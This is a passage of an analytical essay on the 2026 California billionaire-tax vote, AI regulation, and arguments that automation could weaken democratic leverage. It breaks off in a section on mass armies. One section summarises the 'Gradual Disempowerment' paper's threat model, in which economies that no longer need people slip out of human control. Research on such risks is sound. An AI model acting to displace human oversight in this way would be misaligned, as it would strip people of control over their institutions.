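Building a Better California, a committee that opposed Proposition 40 and backed Proposition 42, raised more than $333 million, and opponents of Proposition 40 outspent its supporters ten to one, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Wider counts give larger totals. Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) puts donations from ultra-wealthy opponents at $378.4 million, against $33.5 million for the tax. The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending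 tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026), using filings up to 17 November, found that more than half a billion dollars went to fighting the tax and promoting two measures against it.

Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily fits this campaign well. About 80 donors supplied the committee's money. Some two dozen of them or their representatives held a conference call every Tuesday for months to review polls and press one another to give more, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, gave $33 million. His estimated fortune is $17.5 billion, so a 5% tax could have cost him about $875 million. Even if the tax had raised only $30 billion, the campaign's $378 million would have been about 1.3% of that, so the campaign was a good investment for billionaires as a group if it raised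 the chance of defeating the tax by as little as two percentage points.

Ynetnews, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that organisers knew Californians had little sympathy for billionaires, so the donors stayed out of sight and the advertisements featured emergency workers and local organisations. Supporters presented Proposition 42 as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, although billionaires supplied $159 million of its funding.

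Support for the tax fell during the campaign, and Proposition 3 provides some evidence that advertising contributed. This separate measure, to make permanent an existing income tax on high earners, had little organised opposition, but its support fell as voters saw advertisements against the billionaire tax. Tia Orr, who directs the state council of the union SEIU, told the Los Angeles Times that this caused "some panic at the end". Unions and their allies spent about $80 million to rescue a measure they had expected to pass cheaply.

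But the same donors did not win every campaign they funded. Building a Better California also supported Proposition 41, which would have required audits of programmes funded by new special taxes, and nearly 55% of voters rejected it. In Texas, Elon Musk spent $224 million on the losing side of that year's elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California nixed a billionaire tax* (2026).

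These results agree with older research on ballot measures. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were much better at blocking measures than at passing them, because voters who are unsure tend to vote no. John Matsusaka, an economist who studies direct democracy, told Jefferson Public Radio that money does not change people's values on core issues but can be used to exploit uncertainty. The campaign had plenty of uncertainty to exploit, because the tax was new and applied to assets that are hard to value. Proposition 42 is more worrying for anyone who hopes voters can check the rich, because its backers had to persuade a majority to vote yes.

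### The case that voters had good reasons

Many of the tax's opponents were not billionaires or their employees. They included Governor Gavin Newsom, his elected successor Xavier Becerra, the California Teachers Association, and Planned Parenthood. The state Democratic Party and the California Federation of Labor Unions supported the tax. Brandon Castillo, a political strategist, told the Los Angeles Times that the Democratic opponents gave moderate voters a "permission slip" to vote no.

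Newsom argued that the revenue would be temporary and would go almost entirely to healthcare, and that a tax in one state would drive rich residents to others. He preferred a national tax on billionaires. Dolan and Iyer, in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*, note that he was considering a run for president in 2028, which may have made him less willing to antagonize wealthy donors. In June the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but his office still called the tax fundamentally flawed. The prospect of a public vote led the governor to negotiate, but he made no concessions.

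Estimates of the tax's revenue differ partly because of disagreement over which billionaires had already left California. The California Budget & Policy Center counts roughly 250 billionaires in the state with a combined $2 trillion, and a 5% tax on that would raise the $100 billion that supporters promised. A study from Stanford's Hoover Institution at first predicted about $40 billion. CBS News reports a later Stanford estimate of about $30 billion, on the grounds that departing billionaires such as Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had taken $540 billion, or 30% of the total, with them.

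Those departures explain less than half the gap. A 5% tax on the remaining 70% would still raise about $63 billion. The lower estimate also allows for tax avoidance and lawsuits that might overturn the tax. *Proposition 40*, from the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, said only that the tax would probably raise "tens of billions of dollars" over several years.

Opponents also said that the state would lose income tax every year from billionaires who left. An open letter from economists who supported the measure, including Daron Acemoglu, said that billionaires' state income tax between 2019 and 2025 amounted to 1.6% of a $1.4 trillion gain in their wealth. That is about $22 billion, or roughly $3.5 billion a year. If every billionaire left for good, the state would lose $30 billion in under nine years but would need almost thirty to lose $100 billion. The Legislative Analyst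 expected a loss of less than $1 billion a year. At an interest rate of 3%, losing $1 billion every year for ever is equivalent to losing about $33 billion today, so even on that milder forecast the tax might not have paid for itself if it raised only $30 billion. (These are rough calculations from the published figures.)

The tax would have applied to anyone living in California on 1 January 2026, so a billionaire who left after the vote would still have owed it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, nonetheless said that he would probably leave if it passed, according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*. Leaving could have protected him from later taxes and deprived the state of his future income tax. Voters had reason to take such warnings seriously because Brin had already moved. But he had moved regardless of how they would vote, so by November his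 move was a reason to vote against the tax only as a warning about what future proposals might cost.

The effect of the money is difficult to separate from the merits of the arguments against the tax, because the campaign paid to publicise those arguments. A voter who feared that the tax would harm the state budget might have got that idea from Newsom, a teacher or an advertisement that Brin funded. Polls suggest that voters objected to this tax more than to the principle of taxing billionaires more. In one poll cited by Jefferson Public Radio, 45% preferred to tax billionaires more to pay for public services, and 35% preferred to keep them in the state for their taxes and jobs. Only 46% supported Proposition 40, close to the share it received.

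### Taxes on high incomes did better

Other measures on the November ballot taxed high incomes instead of wealth, and most of them succeeded.

| State and measure | What voters decided | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, Proposition 40 | Rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth | About 52% against |
| California, Proposition 42 | Banned new taxes on financial and other personal assets | About 51% for |
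| California, Proposition 3 | Made higher income tax rates for the top 2% permanent | About 59% for, in early counts |
| Washington, Initiative 645 | Kept a new 9.9% tax on incomes above $1 million | 58% against repeal |
| Colorado, Amendment 87 | Replaced a flat income tax with rates of up to 8.4% | 51.7% for |

Colorado certified its results on 27 November (KUNC, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*, 2026), but California had until 11 December to post its own, so its figures could still change slightly.

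Washington's tax had several advantages that Proposition 40 lacked. The legislature had already passed it, so uncertain voters who voted no on repeal were voting to keep the tax. Governor Bob Ferguson and the main unions supported it, and Greenstone, in *WA millionaires tax supporters claim victory as repeal effort concedes*, reports that its defenders raised far more money than the repeal campaign. The ballot also carried a warning that repeal would reduce funding for education and healthcare. The better-funded side won in both states, but in Washington that side wanted to tax the rich. Because the two elections differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

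Washington State's tax will fund cash rebates of up to $1,330 for 460,000 more households, according to The New Republic's *Washington State Votes to Keep Making Millionaires Pay Their Share*. Nobody will owe the tax until 2029, and opponents have challenged it in state court.

Colorado's result surprised people who had followed its politics, because voters there had refused for 15 years to raise taxes for schools. Gonzales, in *Proposition NN and Amendment 87 reverse years of K-12 funding failure*, describes a strong Democratic turnout and a ballot chart showing that most taxpayers would pay less under the new rates. The increases fall on incomes above $500,000. Lorena Garcia, a Democratic state representative, said that taxing the wealthy for its own sake moves some voters, but the money has to pay for something they value.

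The trend was not uniform. Keller reports in *Income tax measures split voters on Tuesday* that North Carolina voters capped their state's income tax at 3.5%, while Iowa voters required two-thirds of each legislative chamber to approve any increase. On the same ballot as the billionaire tax, Californians voted 50.2% to 49.8% against letting state and local governments fund election campaigns, according to CalMatters' *Prop. 4 fails, ending latest effort to allow taxpayer funding* (2026). Supporters had hoped public money would help candidates without rich donors.

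These votes are good evidence that a majority can tax high earners in peacetime, without the mass conscription that Scheve and Stasavage found behind the steepest taxes of the twentieth century. Proposition 3 preserves a substantial $5 billion to $15 billion a year, so in seven to twenty years it will raise as much as supporters hoped to get from the billionaires at once. But it extends a tax that high earners already paid, so they are no worse off than before the vote.

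Income taxes also take relatively little from the largest fortunes. Someone whose shares rise by $10 billion owes no income tax on the gain until he sells them, and he can borrow against them instead. A society that wanted to share the gains from AI would need to tax that wealth while the owners still held it, or buy or demand a stake in the companies. Of the measures in the table, only Proposition 40 would have taxed such gains directly, and it lost in a heavily Democratic state in a very good year for Democrats.

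Supporters of the tax point out that more than 47% of voters backed it, even though no state had tried such a tax and opponents spent ten times as much. SEIU-UHW has said it may propose another in 2028. Becerra called the level of support "a clear signal" that people think some Californians are not paying their share, but he did not say what he would do about it.

### Opposition to AI and data centres

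Public hostility to AI is broader than support for any particular tax. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and one in ten said the reverse. That same year, Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development.

Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* suggests that much of the hostility to AI is resentment of the very small group of rich men who make the main decisions about it, which would make AI part of the argument over inequality. The guess is plausible, but the essay offers no data to separate this resentment from worries about jobs or electricity bills. Polls also do not show how many people would change their vote over AI.

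Local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, has had more tangible effects. Companies need land, water, electricity and usually permission to build, and residents can press local officials to refuse. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project linked to Amazon after crowds filled its meetings. In December the council in nearby Chandler rejected another 7–0. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks these disputes, estimated that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025.

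Voters have also punished officials over electricity prices. In November 2025 Georgians voted two Republicans off the commission that regulates the state's power companies, each by more than 20 points. Two months later Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and to stop asking towns for property tax breaks.

Microsoft's promise counts as a concession because the company agreed to bear costs it might have passed on. But the concession is small relative to the wealth at stake, and a company that meets resistance in one town can often build in another. The developers in Tucson revived their project outside the city's control, with a cooling system that used less water. The neighbours' complaints changed how the developers would build the project but gave no one a share of its earnings.

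### Rules that bind and promises that do not

California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Since January 2026 the law has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them to punish employees who raise concerns. An Illinois law that took effect the same month forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring.

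Both laws are binding, but neither requires AI companies to share their wealth. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is negligible to a company that investors value at hundreds of billions. Anthropic said it already followed many of the practices the law requires, so its support for the law is weak evidence that public pressure forced it to do anything costly. A company may also support a rule that makes its competitors adopt the same precautions.

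The White House accord of September 2026 is even weaker. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If a signatory ignores it, the public has only the remedies it had before, such as pressing Congress for a law. The accord has the same commitment problem, and it doesn't change the formal rules, which would at least have made a promise more awkward to break.

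AI investors and companies have also tried to influence who writes the binding rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Talking Points Memo, citing a report in Semafor, judged that the group came off badly in the attack. This was months before the primary, so it showed that the attack could attract sympathy for Bores, but not that voters would reject the group's candidates.

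In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation. Such divisions can help the public, as competition among Roman politicians once helped the crowd. Voters who want stricter rules now have a rich ally, but that ally chooses which rules to back with its money. A company that supports safety tests might not support a heavy tax on its shareholders.

### Employees who are hard to replace

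AI researchers have leverage that most voters lack, because their employers cannot easily replace them and competitors would gladly hire them. This gives weight to "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter about the speed of AI development. If a few hundred experienced researchers threatened to resign, they could delay a company's next model more than a much larger crowd of protesters outside its offices could.

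In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Besides being loyal to him, they had a financial reason to want him back, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees who own shares would lose money if the public took a large part of the company, so they are more likely to use their leverage for demands about safety than for demands about sharing wealth.

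In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025, with competition for military contracts growing, it removed that promise from its principles.

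## If the economy no longer needs most people's work

Most workers have some leverage over their employers, though less than AI researchers have, and several writers expect AI to take it away. These writers argue that elites extended the vote and paid for public schools because they needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI ends that need, they expect most people to lose their political power along with their economic value.

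### Three versions of the argument

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, set out an early version of this argument in 2021. He started from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that industrialization made elites less afraid of democracy and also made it riskier for them to refuse it. They had less to fear because rebels can divide an estate into small farms but cannot divide a car factory without wrecking it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from tax-funded schools because they needed workers who could read. Refusing democracy became riskier because cities made it easier for crowds to gather and governments had to arm common people to fill mass armies.

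Garfinkel thinks full automation would reverse most of this. A strike would cost owners nothing, and educating the public would bring them no return. Owners would also have more to lose from elections, because many voters would live on welfare payments and nobody could claim that the owners had earned their incomes by working. He guessed there is about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, if people and states still exist then.

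He is confident partly because states have existed for about five thousand years and democracy has been common for only two hundred. That record cannot show whether the shift to democracy is permanent. His use of the theory also leaves a gap, because if owners of mobile capital can tolerate democracy, as Boix argued, the owners of AI may tolerate it too.

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine emphasized government revenue. They call the danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government that relies on wage taxes has a reason to fund schools and roads, because it gains when its citizens become more productive. It would have much less reason to do so if it relied instead on taxes from a few AI companies. Drago and Laine worry that even if parents will always want human teachers, as some people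 argue, nobody with money will have an incentive to pay for the school.

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money to tell whether this is happening. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because oil runs out and people still have to work the wells.

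In both of these versions an elite stays in charge, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the elite could lose control. According to the paper, economies and governments serve human needs partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. It is easy to overlook how much depends on this need for people, because nobody has seen a society that didn't need them.

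On this account, the outcome doesn't require anyone to want it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to a competitor that leaves them to faster machines, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software, which gives them another reason to choose software. Students and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement. The companies that profit can then spend money to defeat laws that would slow the change.

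Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or benefits but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the harsher one, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms. The milder outcome would look like ordinary prosperity for years, so it would be hard to recognise in time, and the theory is hard to test for the same reason.

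All three versions rely on a disputed account of the past. Elites often extended the vote to property owners first, and Treisman argues that most rulers who brought in democracy did so by mistake. Retired people also show that a group can keep a large income without working. Pensions are among the biggest items of public spending in rich democracies, and politicians who threaten them risk losing elections. But pensioners worked and paid contributions, and younger voters protect pensions partly because they expect to need them. People who had never had jobs would need some other claim to an income that other voters accepted.

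### Governments that live on oil

Rentier states live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their people's work. If political power depends on economic usefulness, people in these states should find it harder to win concessions.

*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and reward supporters.

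Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Most earlier studies compared oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones, but such countries can differ in many other ways, as Saudi Arabia and Denmark do. A dictatorship may also end up depending on oil because it drives away other industries, so bad government could be the cause of oil dependence rather than the result. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

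Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect on democracy until the 1970s, but a strong one from about 1980. An effect could not have shown up in most of the earlier years, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars). A handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments seized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms as oil prices soared. After 1980, autocracies without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 per person, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500.

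Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Because most of these countries had become more democratic, Haber and Menaldo judged that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of the 53. Andersen and Ross point out that this comparison lacks a control group. Countries without oil had moved towards democracy faster, so the oil producers could have been falling behind even as they became more democratic.

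The break around 1980 fits the history of the oil industry, and the result holds for any dividing year between 1982 and 1990. But the later decades include one large wave of democratisation, much of it in Latin America and the former Soviet bloc, while many of the largest oil producers are in the Middle East. Other features of that region, such as foreign military support for its monarchs, may explain some of the difference.

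If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect autocrats only when its profits moved from companies to governments. Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government that wanted AI revenue would have to tax them or take a stake in them. The stakes Altman and Sanders have proposed might give every citizen a share of the profits, but they would also give the government an income that did not depend on citizens' work.

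Norway's experience suggests that an established democracy can handle such an income. Norway had competitive elections, a capable civil service and a free press before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Its government now invests the oil revenue in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is only a partial guide, because most Norwegian adults have jobs and the government gets well over half its revenue from sources other than oil.

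Even rulers who don't need their subjects' taxes can fear revolt. In early 2011, as the Arab Spring spread, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending, including on housing, unemployment benefits and bonuses for state employees. That was roughly $7,000 per Saudi citizen, spread over several years. Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500 at the time) and more than a year of free basic food.

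These were real concessions, but they gave nobody any power. The Saudi package included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which controls the police, and the government restated its ban on protests. After oil prices fell, the government cut subsidies and introduced a sales tax, which it tripled in 2020, and citizens had no vote they could use to resist.

Fear of revolt also helps explain why some oil states treat their people much better than others. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and Eibl and Hertog argue that such threats push rulers of oil states to build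 welfare systems. Drago and Laine accept the finding but expect AI to help governments detect and suppress revolts. Their argument then depends more on repression than on the loss of work, because if Eibl and Hertog are right, rulers who don't need their people's work still can't neglect them while they fear a revolt.

The Gulf's workforce also counts against the idea that doing an economy's work gives people political power. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. They do most of the private-sector work and have few political rights, while citizens receive subsidies and often hold secure government jobs. Foreign workers are essential as a group, but employers can replace any one of them and the government can deport those who strike. Citizenship protects people there better than economic usefulness does, though that protection is at the ruler's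 discretion.

### Landlords who bought tractors

Farming is a closer precedent in one respect, because machines replaced workers an elite had depended on. In 1966 the sociologist Barrington Moore argued that landowners oppose democracy when they rely on many cheap labourers. A democratic government might give those labourers schooling, legal protection or welfare benefits, any of which would make it easier for them to leave or demand higher wages.

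David Samuels and Henry Thomson extended Moore's argument in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020). They argue that once tractors replace labourers, landowners have much less reason to repress those labourers, so they stop defending autocracy. The landowners may not come to support democracy, but they no longer use their power to oppose it.

The machines often arrived quickly. Growers in California had 25 mechanical tomato harvesters in 1961 and 1,000 in 1967, enough to pick about 80% of the crop's acreage. In the American South, machines picked 42% of the cotton in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade.

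Samuels and Thomson tested the idea using worldwide records of tractors per hectare of arable land from 1930 to 2009, mostly from after 1960. They asked whether countries became more democratic in the years after their farms became more mechanised. An increase of one standard deviation in mechanisation was associated with a gain of about 16 points on a 100-point scale of democracy. The association shrank by about 40% once they allowed for national income and how many countries in the region were democratic. It weakened again when they controlled for worldwide changes from year to year, and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level on two of their three measures of democracy.

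Samuels and Thomson call this evidence preliminary and correlational. They had no direct data on what landowners wanted, and tractors spread in the same decades as secondary schools and television. Still, an elite seems to have become more willing to accept people's rights after it stopped needing their labour, which is the opposite of what Garfinkel's argument would suggest.

The effects on farm workers were less encouraging. After machines took over the rice harvest in parts of Malaysia, landowners stopped giving workers a midday meal, dropped the end-of-season feast, and pushed tenants off the land. The landowners had less reason either to control the poor or to look after them. Samuels and Thomson add that landowners had less to fear from democracy partly because mechanisation had left farm workers politically weak.

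Many displaced farm workers could also move to cities, where parties wanted their votes and factory jobs gave them some leverage over employers to replace what they had lost over landlords. Full automation would leave displaced workers no other industry that needed them. The precedent is also weak on taxes. Tractors gave landlords one less reason to fear democracy, because they no longer needed cheap and obedient labour. The owners of AI companies do not rely on that kind of labour now. The main threat they face from voters is taxation, which automation would make more likely.

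### The loss of a brake on inequality

Even if people kept the vote, they might have far more inequality to correct. Piketty argued that accumulating capital concentrates income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past, because workers were scarce enough to share in the gains. They expect him to be right once machines can replace workers.

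Suppose ten machines earn their owners 4 each and the workers who run them earn 60 in total, so that owners receive 40% of the income. The owners then double the number of machines. If there are too few workers to run them all, each machine might earn only 1.5. The owners' income falls from 40 to 30 while wages rise, say to 80, because employers compete for people who can run the extra machines. But if the new machines need no workers, each might still earn 3.5. The owners then receive 70 and wages may not rise at all. (The numbers are an illustration.)

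Most historical evidence suggests that capital has needed workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the economy as a whole, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for most of modern history, even though the amount of machinery has grown enormously.

If the economy no longer needed most people's work, income would come to be distributed much like wealth. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Poorer families would probably do even worse than the wealth figure suggests, because much of their wealth is in their homes, and an ordinary house contributes almost nothing to making robots or running computers. Shares would gain much more value, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022.

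Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return. The highest they cite for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving would widen the gap. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half its return, the first will be about ten times as rich as the second after fifty years. At present the saver's children eventually face competition from people who earn high wages or start companies, but that competition would disappear if machines did that work.

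Rich investors can also buy into young companies that are closed to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. Someone whose pension fund buys only listed shares may miss years of a company's fastest growth.

Trammell and Patel nevertheless think redistribution would become easier in one way. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners heavily because they want people to work hard and start businesses. If machines did the work, that reason would disappear. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But both points assume that voters still control the government. In reply to Garfinkel, Trammell and Patel say that people might keep some power through their ability to cause damage, but do not show how a democracy could safely depend on that.

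Capital that can move abroad would make redistribution harder. An owner can avoid a tax by building his next factory in another country, without moving the existing one. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, he can put all his earnings from both into the other. He would take most of a decade to have twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax if his capital earns 5% a year, but less than a year if it earns 100%. Owners would also have more places to build, since a factory without workers does not need to be near a skilled population. The departure of billionaires that some warned of in California may therefore be a mild version of a problem that fast-growing automated industries would make worse.

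Governments could agree on a common tax, and large economies have sometimes forced smaller ones to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But a tax haven full of automated factories could become large enough to ignore such threats. Governments could also tax land and minerals, which nobody can move abroad, but these account for only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel recommend taxing large inheritances in particular, because people usually care less about what they leave behind than about what they can spend themselves.

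### Whether wages would vanish and who would pay the tax

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that AI may reduce the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, but he thinks a falling share is very different from one that approaches zero. The share would approach zero only if machines became perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people have any advantage, or if capital kept growing relative to labour forever.

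Capital can keep growing indefinitely only if each new machine earns enough to be worth building, however many already exist. Rapid progress makes that harder because it makes equipment obsolete. If a computer chip loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, the chip must earn 33% a year to attract investment. Capital stops growing once additional machines would earn too little to attract investment. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might level off at 60%, 70% or 80%.

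This is a good objection to claims that all income will go to owners, but it is less reassuring about political leverage. If the labour share fell from 60% to 30%, governments would have to replace much of the revenue they now get from taxing wages, and strikes would interrupt a smaller part of the economy. Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation also allows some people to keep working for high pay. Most people could lose their bargaining power long before the labour share came near zero.

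Albrecht's argument about taxes concerns the decades in which the economy still needs workers. Suppose investors insist on earning 4% after tax. With a 20% tax on capital income, an investment must earn 5% before tax to attract their money. Investors will no longer build anything that would have earned between 4% and 5%, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. Investors still earn 4% on what they invest. If investors respond this strongly, workers pay for a tax that was meant to help them. An agreement among all governments would stop investors from moving their money to avoid the tax, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

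He sees a contradiction here. Trammell and Patel's prediction of extreme inequality requires capital to expand readily whenever it is profitable, but the same responsiveness means that taxing capital does more to discourage investment. They concede that their tax would slow growth, but still think it worthwhile. They add that a flat tax on consumption would harm investment less but would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

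The objection is weaker for profits beyond what investors needed to go ahead. A founder who would have started his company to make $1 billion will still start it if he expects to make $100 billion and pay half in tax. Many of the largest technology fortunes probably include such gains, so governments could tax those gains heavily without losing the companies. But it is hard to identify them and tax them without also taxing the ordinary returns that persuade people to invest.

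### Rich democracies and poorer countries

Carles Boix is more hopeful about countries that are already rich and democratic. His *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) reports that democracy collapsed 69 times between 1800 and 2007. Half of these collapses happened in countries with inflation-adjusted incomes below $2,500 per person, and none happened in a country above $10,000. He suggests that wealthy people mind taxes less when they have plenty left, and that growth in Europe and North America has mostly ended the kind of poverty that used to feed revolutions. *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, a later summary of his work, notes that incomes are now ten to fifteen times higher than at the start of industrialisation, which should soften the political effects of automation.

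He also expects elections to correct some of the damage. If automation harms enough voters, politicians who want to keep their jobs have a reason to respond by retraining workers, raising benefits or even blocking some technology. This works only if the change comes slowly enough for governments to react and politicians still answer to voters more than to donors. Boix worries about the second condition, because the richest 0.01% of American households supplied between 10% and 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. Trade unions once gave about as much as this group, but by 2012 they gave only a quarter as much.

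The historical evidence for Boix's argument has weakened since 2007. V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, has reclassified Hungary as an autocracy that holds elections, although its income was well above his threshold. The link between wealth and democracy may also depend on where the wealth comes from. Most rich democracies became rich through the work of educated populations, while several Gulf monarchies are just as rich and have never been democratic. High incomes from AI might therefore protect democracy less than high incomes from wages have. Boix's argument is stronger if it rests on existing institutions, which also seem to have been decisive in Norway.

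Boix is much less optimistic about poorer countries. Many of them began to industrialise by offering foreign companies cheap labour. If robots do that work, companies can move production closer to their customers in rich countries, and the poorer countries may lose factories before they can afford advanced machines of their own. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up. Public pressure offers these countries little help, since a garment worker in Bangladesh cannot vote in American elections or strike against an automated factory in Ohio. Even a generous American system for sharing the profits of AI could leave her with nothing.

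### Bargaining before the leverage is gone

The economy of 2026 is far from fully automated. American employers have well over 150 million people on their payrolls, and unemployment was below 5% at the start of the year. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share of income has risen to as much as 44% in American business outside farming, which leaves workers with more than half. Across the whole economy, capital's share is lower and has changed less.

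AI may already be reducing demand for some workers. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that since late 2022, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. This suggests that employers were hiring fewer beginners and keeping experienced staff, though higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain some of the pattern.

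Forecasts of full automation vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Trammell and Patel cite, the median date for machines able to do all human work was just after 2100, but the researchers gave a 25% chance of this by 2058. AI has advanced quickly since the survey, so they might give earlier dates today.

Workers may also lose leverage before they lose their jobs, so employment figures can be falsely reassuring. A union's threat to strike becomes less convincing once the employer could replace its members, even before any are replaced. Unions therefore have most to gain by bargaining over automation early. In October 2024 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a pay rise of 62% over six years and, a few months later, a contract that kept fully automated terminals out of their ports. But the contract expires in 2030, when they may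 have less power to renew it.

As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, workers who expect to lose their leverage have reason to prefer permanent rights, such as voting shares in a public fund, to a few years of higher wages. But people with secure jobs have little reason to protest, and owners have good reason to delay granting such rights if they expect workers' leverage to fade.

Alaskans set up such an institution early. In 1976, the year before their main oil pipeline opened, they amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid residents an annual dividend from the fund's earnings, and in 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of those earnings on government services. But the constitution protects the fund's principal, not the dividend. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about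 half of the payment, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. Politicians have argued over the amount almost every year since.

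## If force and persuasion no longer need many people

An elite may stop needing soldiers and police as well as workers. Scheve and Stasavage traced the steepest taxes on the rich to wars that required millions of conscripts, and many uprisings have succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot. If machines do more of the fighting and policing, the public could lose both kinds of leverage. AI could also protect an elite from public anger by changing what people think.

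### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

The great powers needed mass armies for little more than a century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces their rise and decline to technology. Before railways, an army could march almost anywhere but had to live largely on the food it found there. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. In 1859 France became the first country to make significant military use of railways. Trains could bring food and ammunition to millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. A century later, guided missiles allowed governments to destroy distant targets without sending an army.

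Onorato and his colleagues studied the wartime armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. The average army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth. The average share of the population under arms stayed below 2% for the first three centuries, then doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth. France mobilised more than 15% of its people in the First World War.

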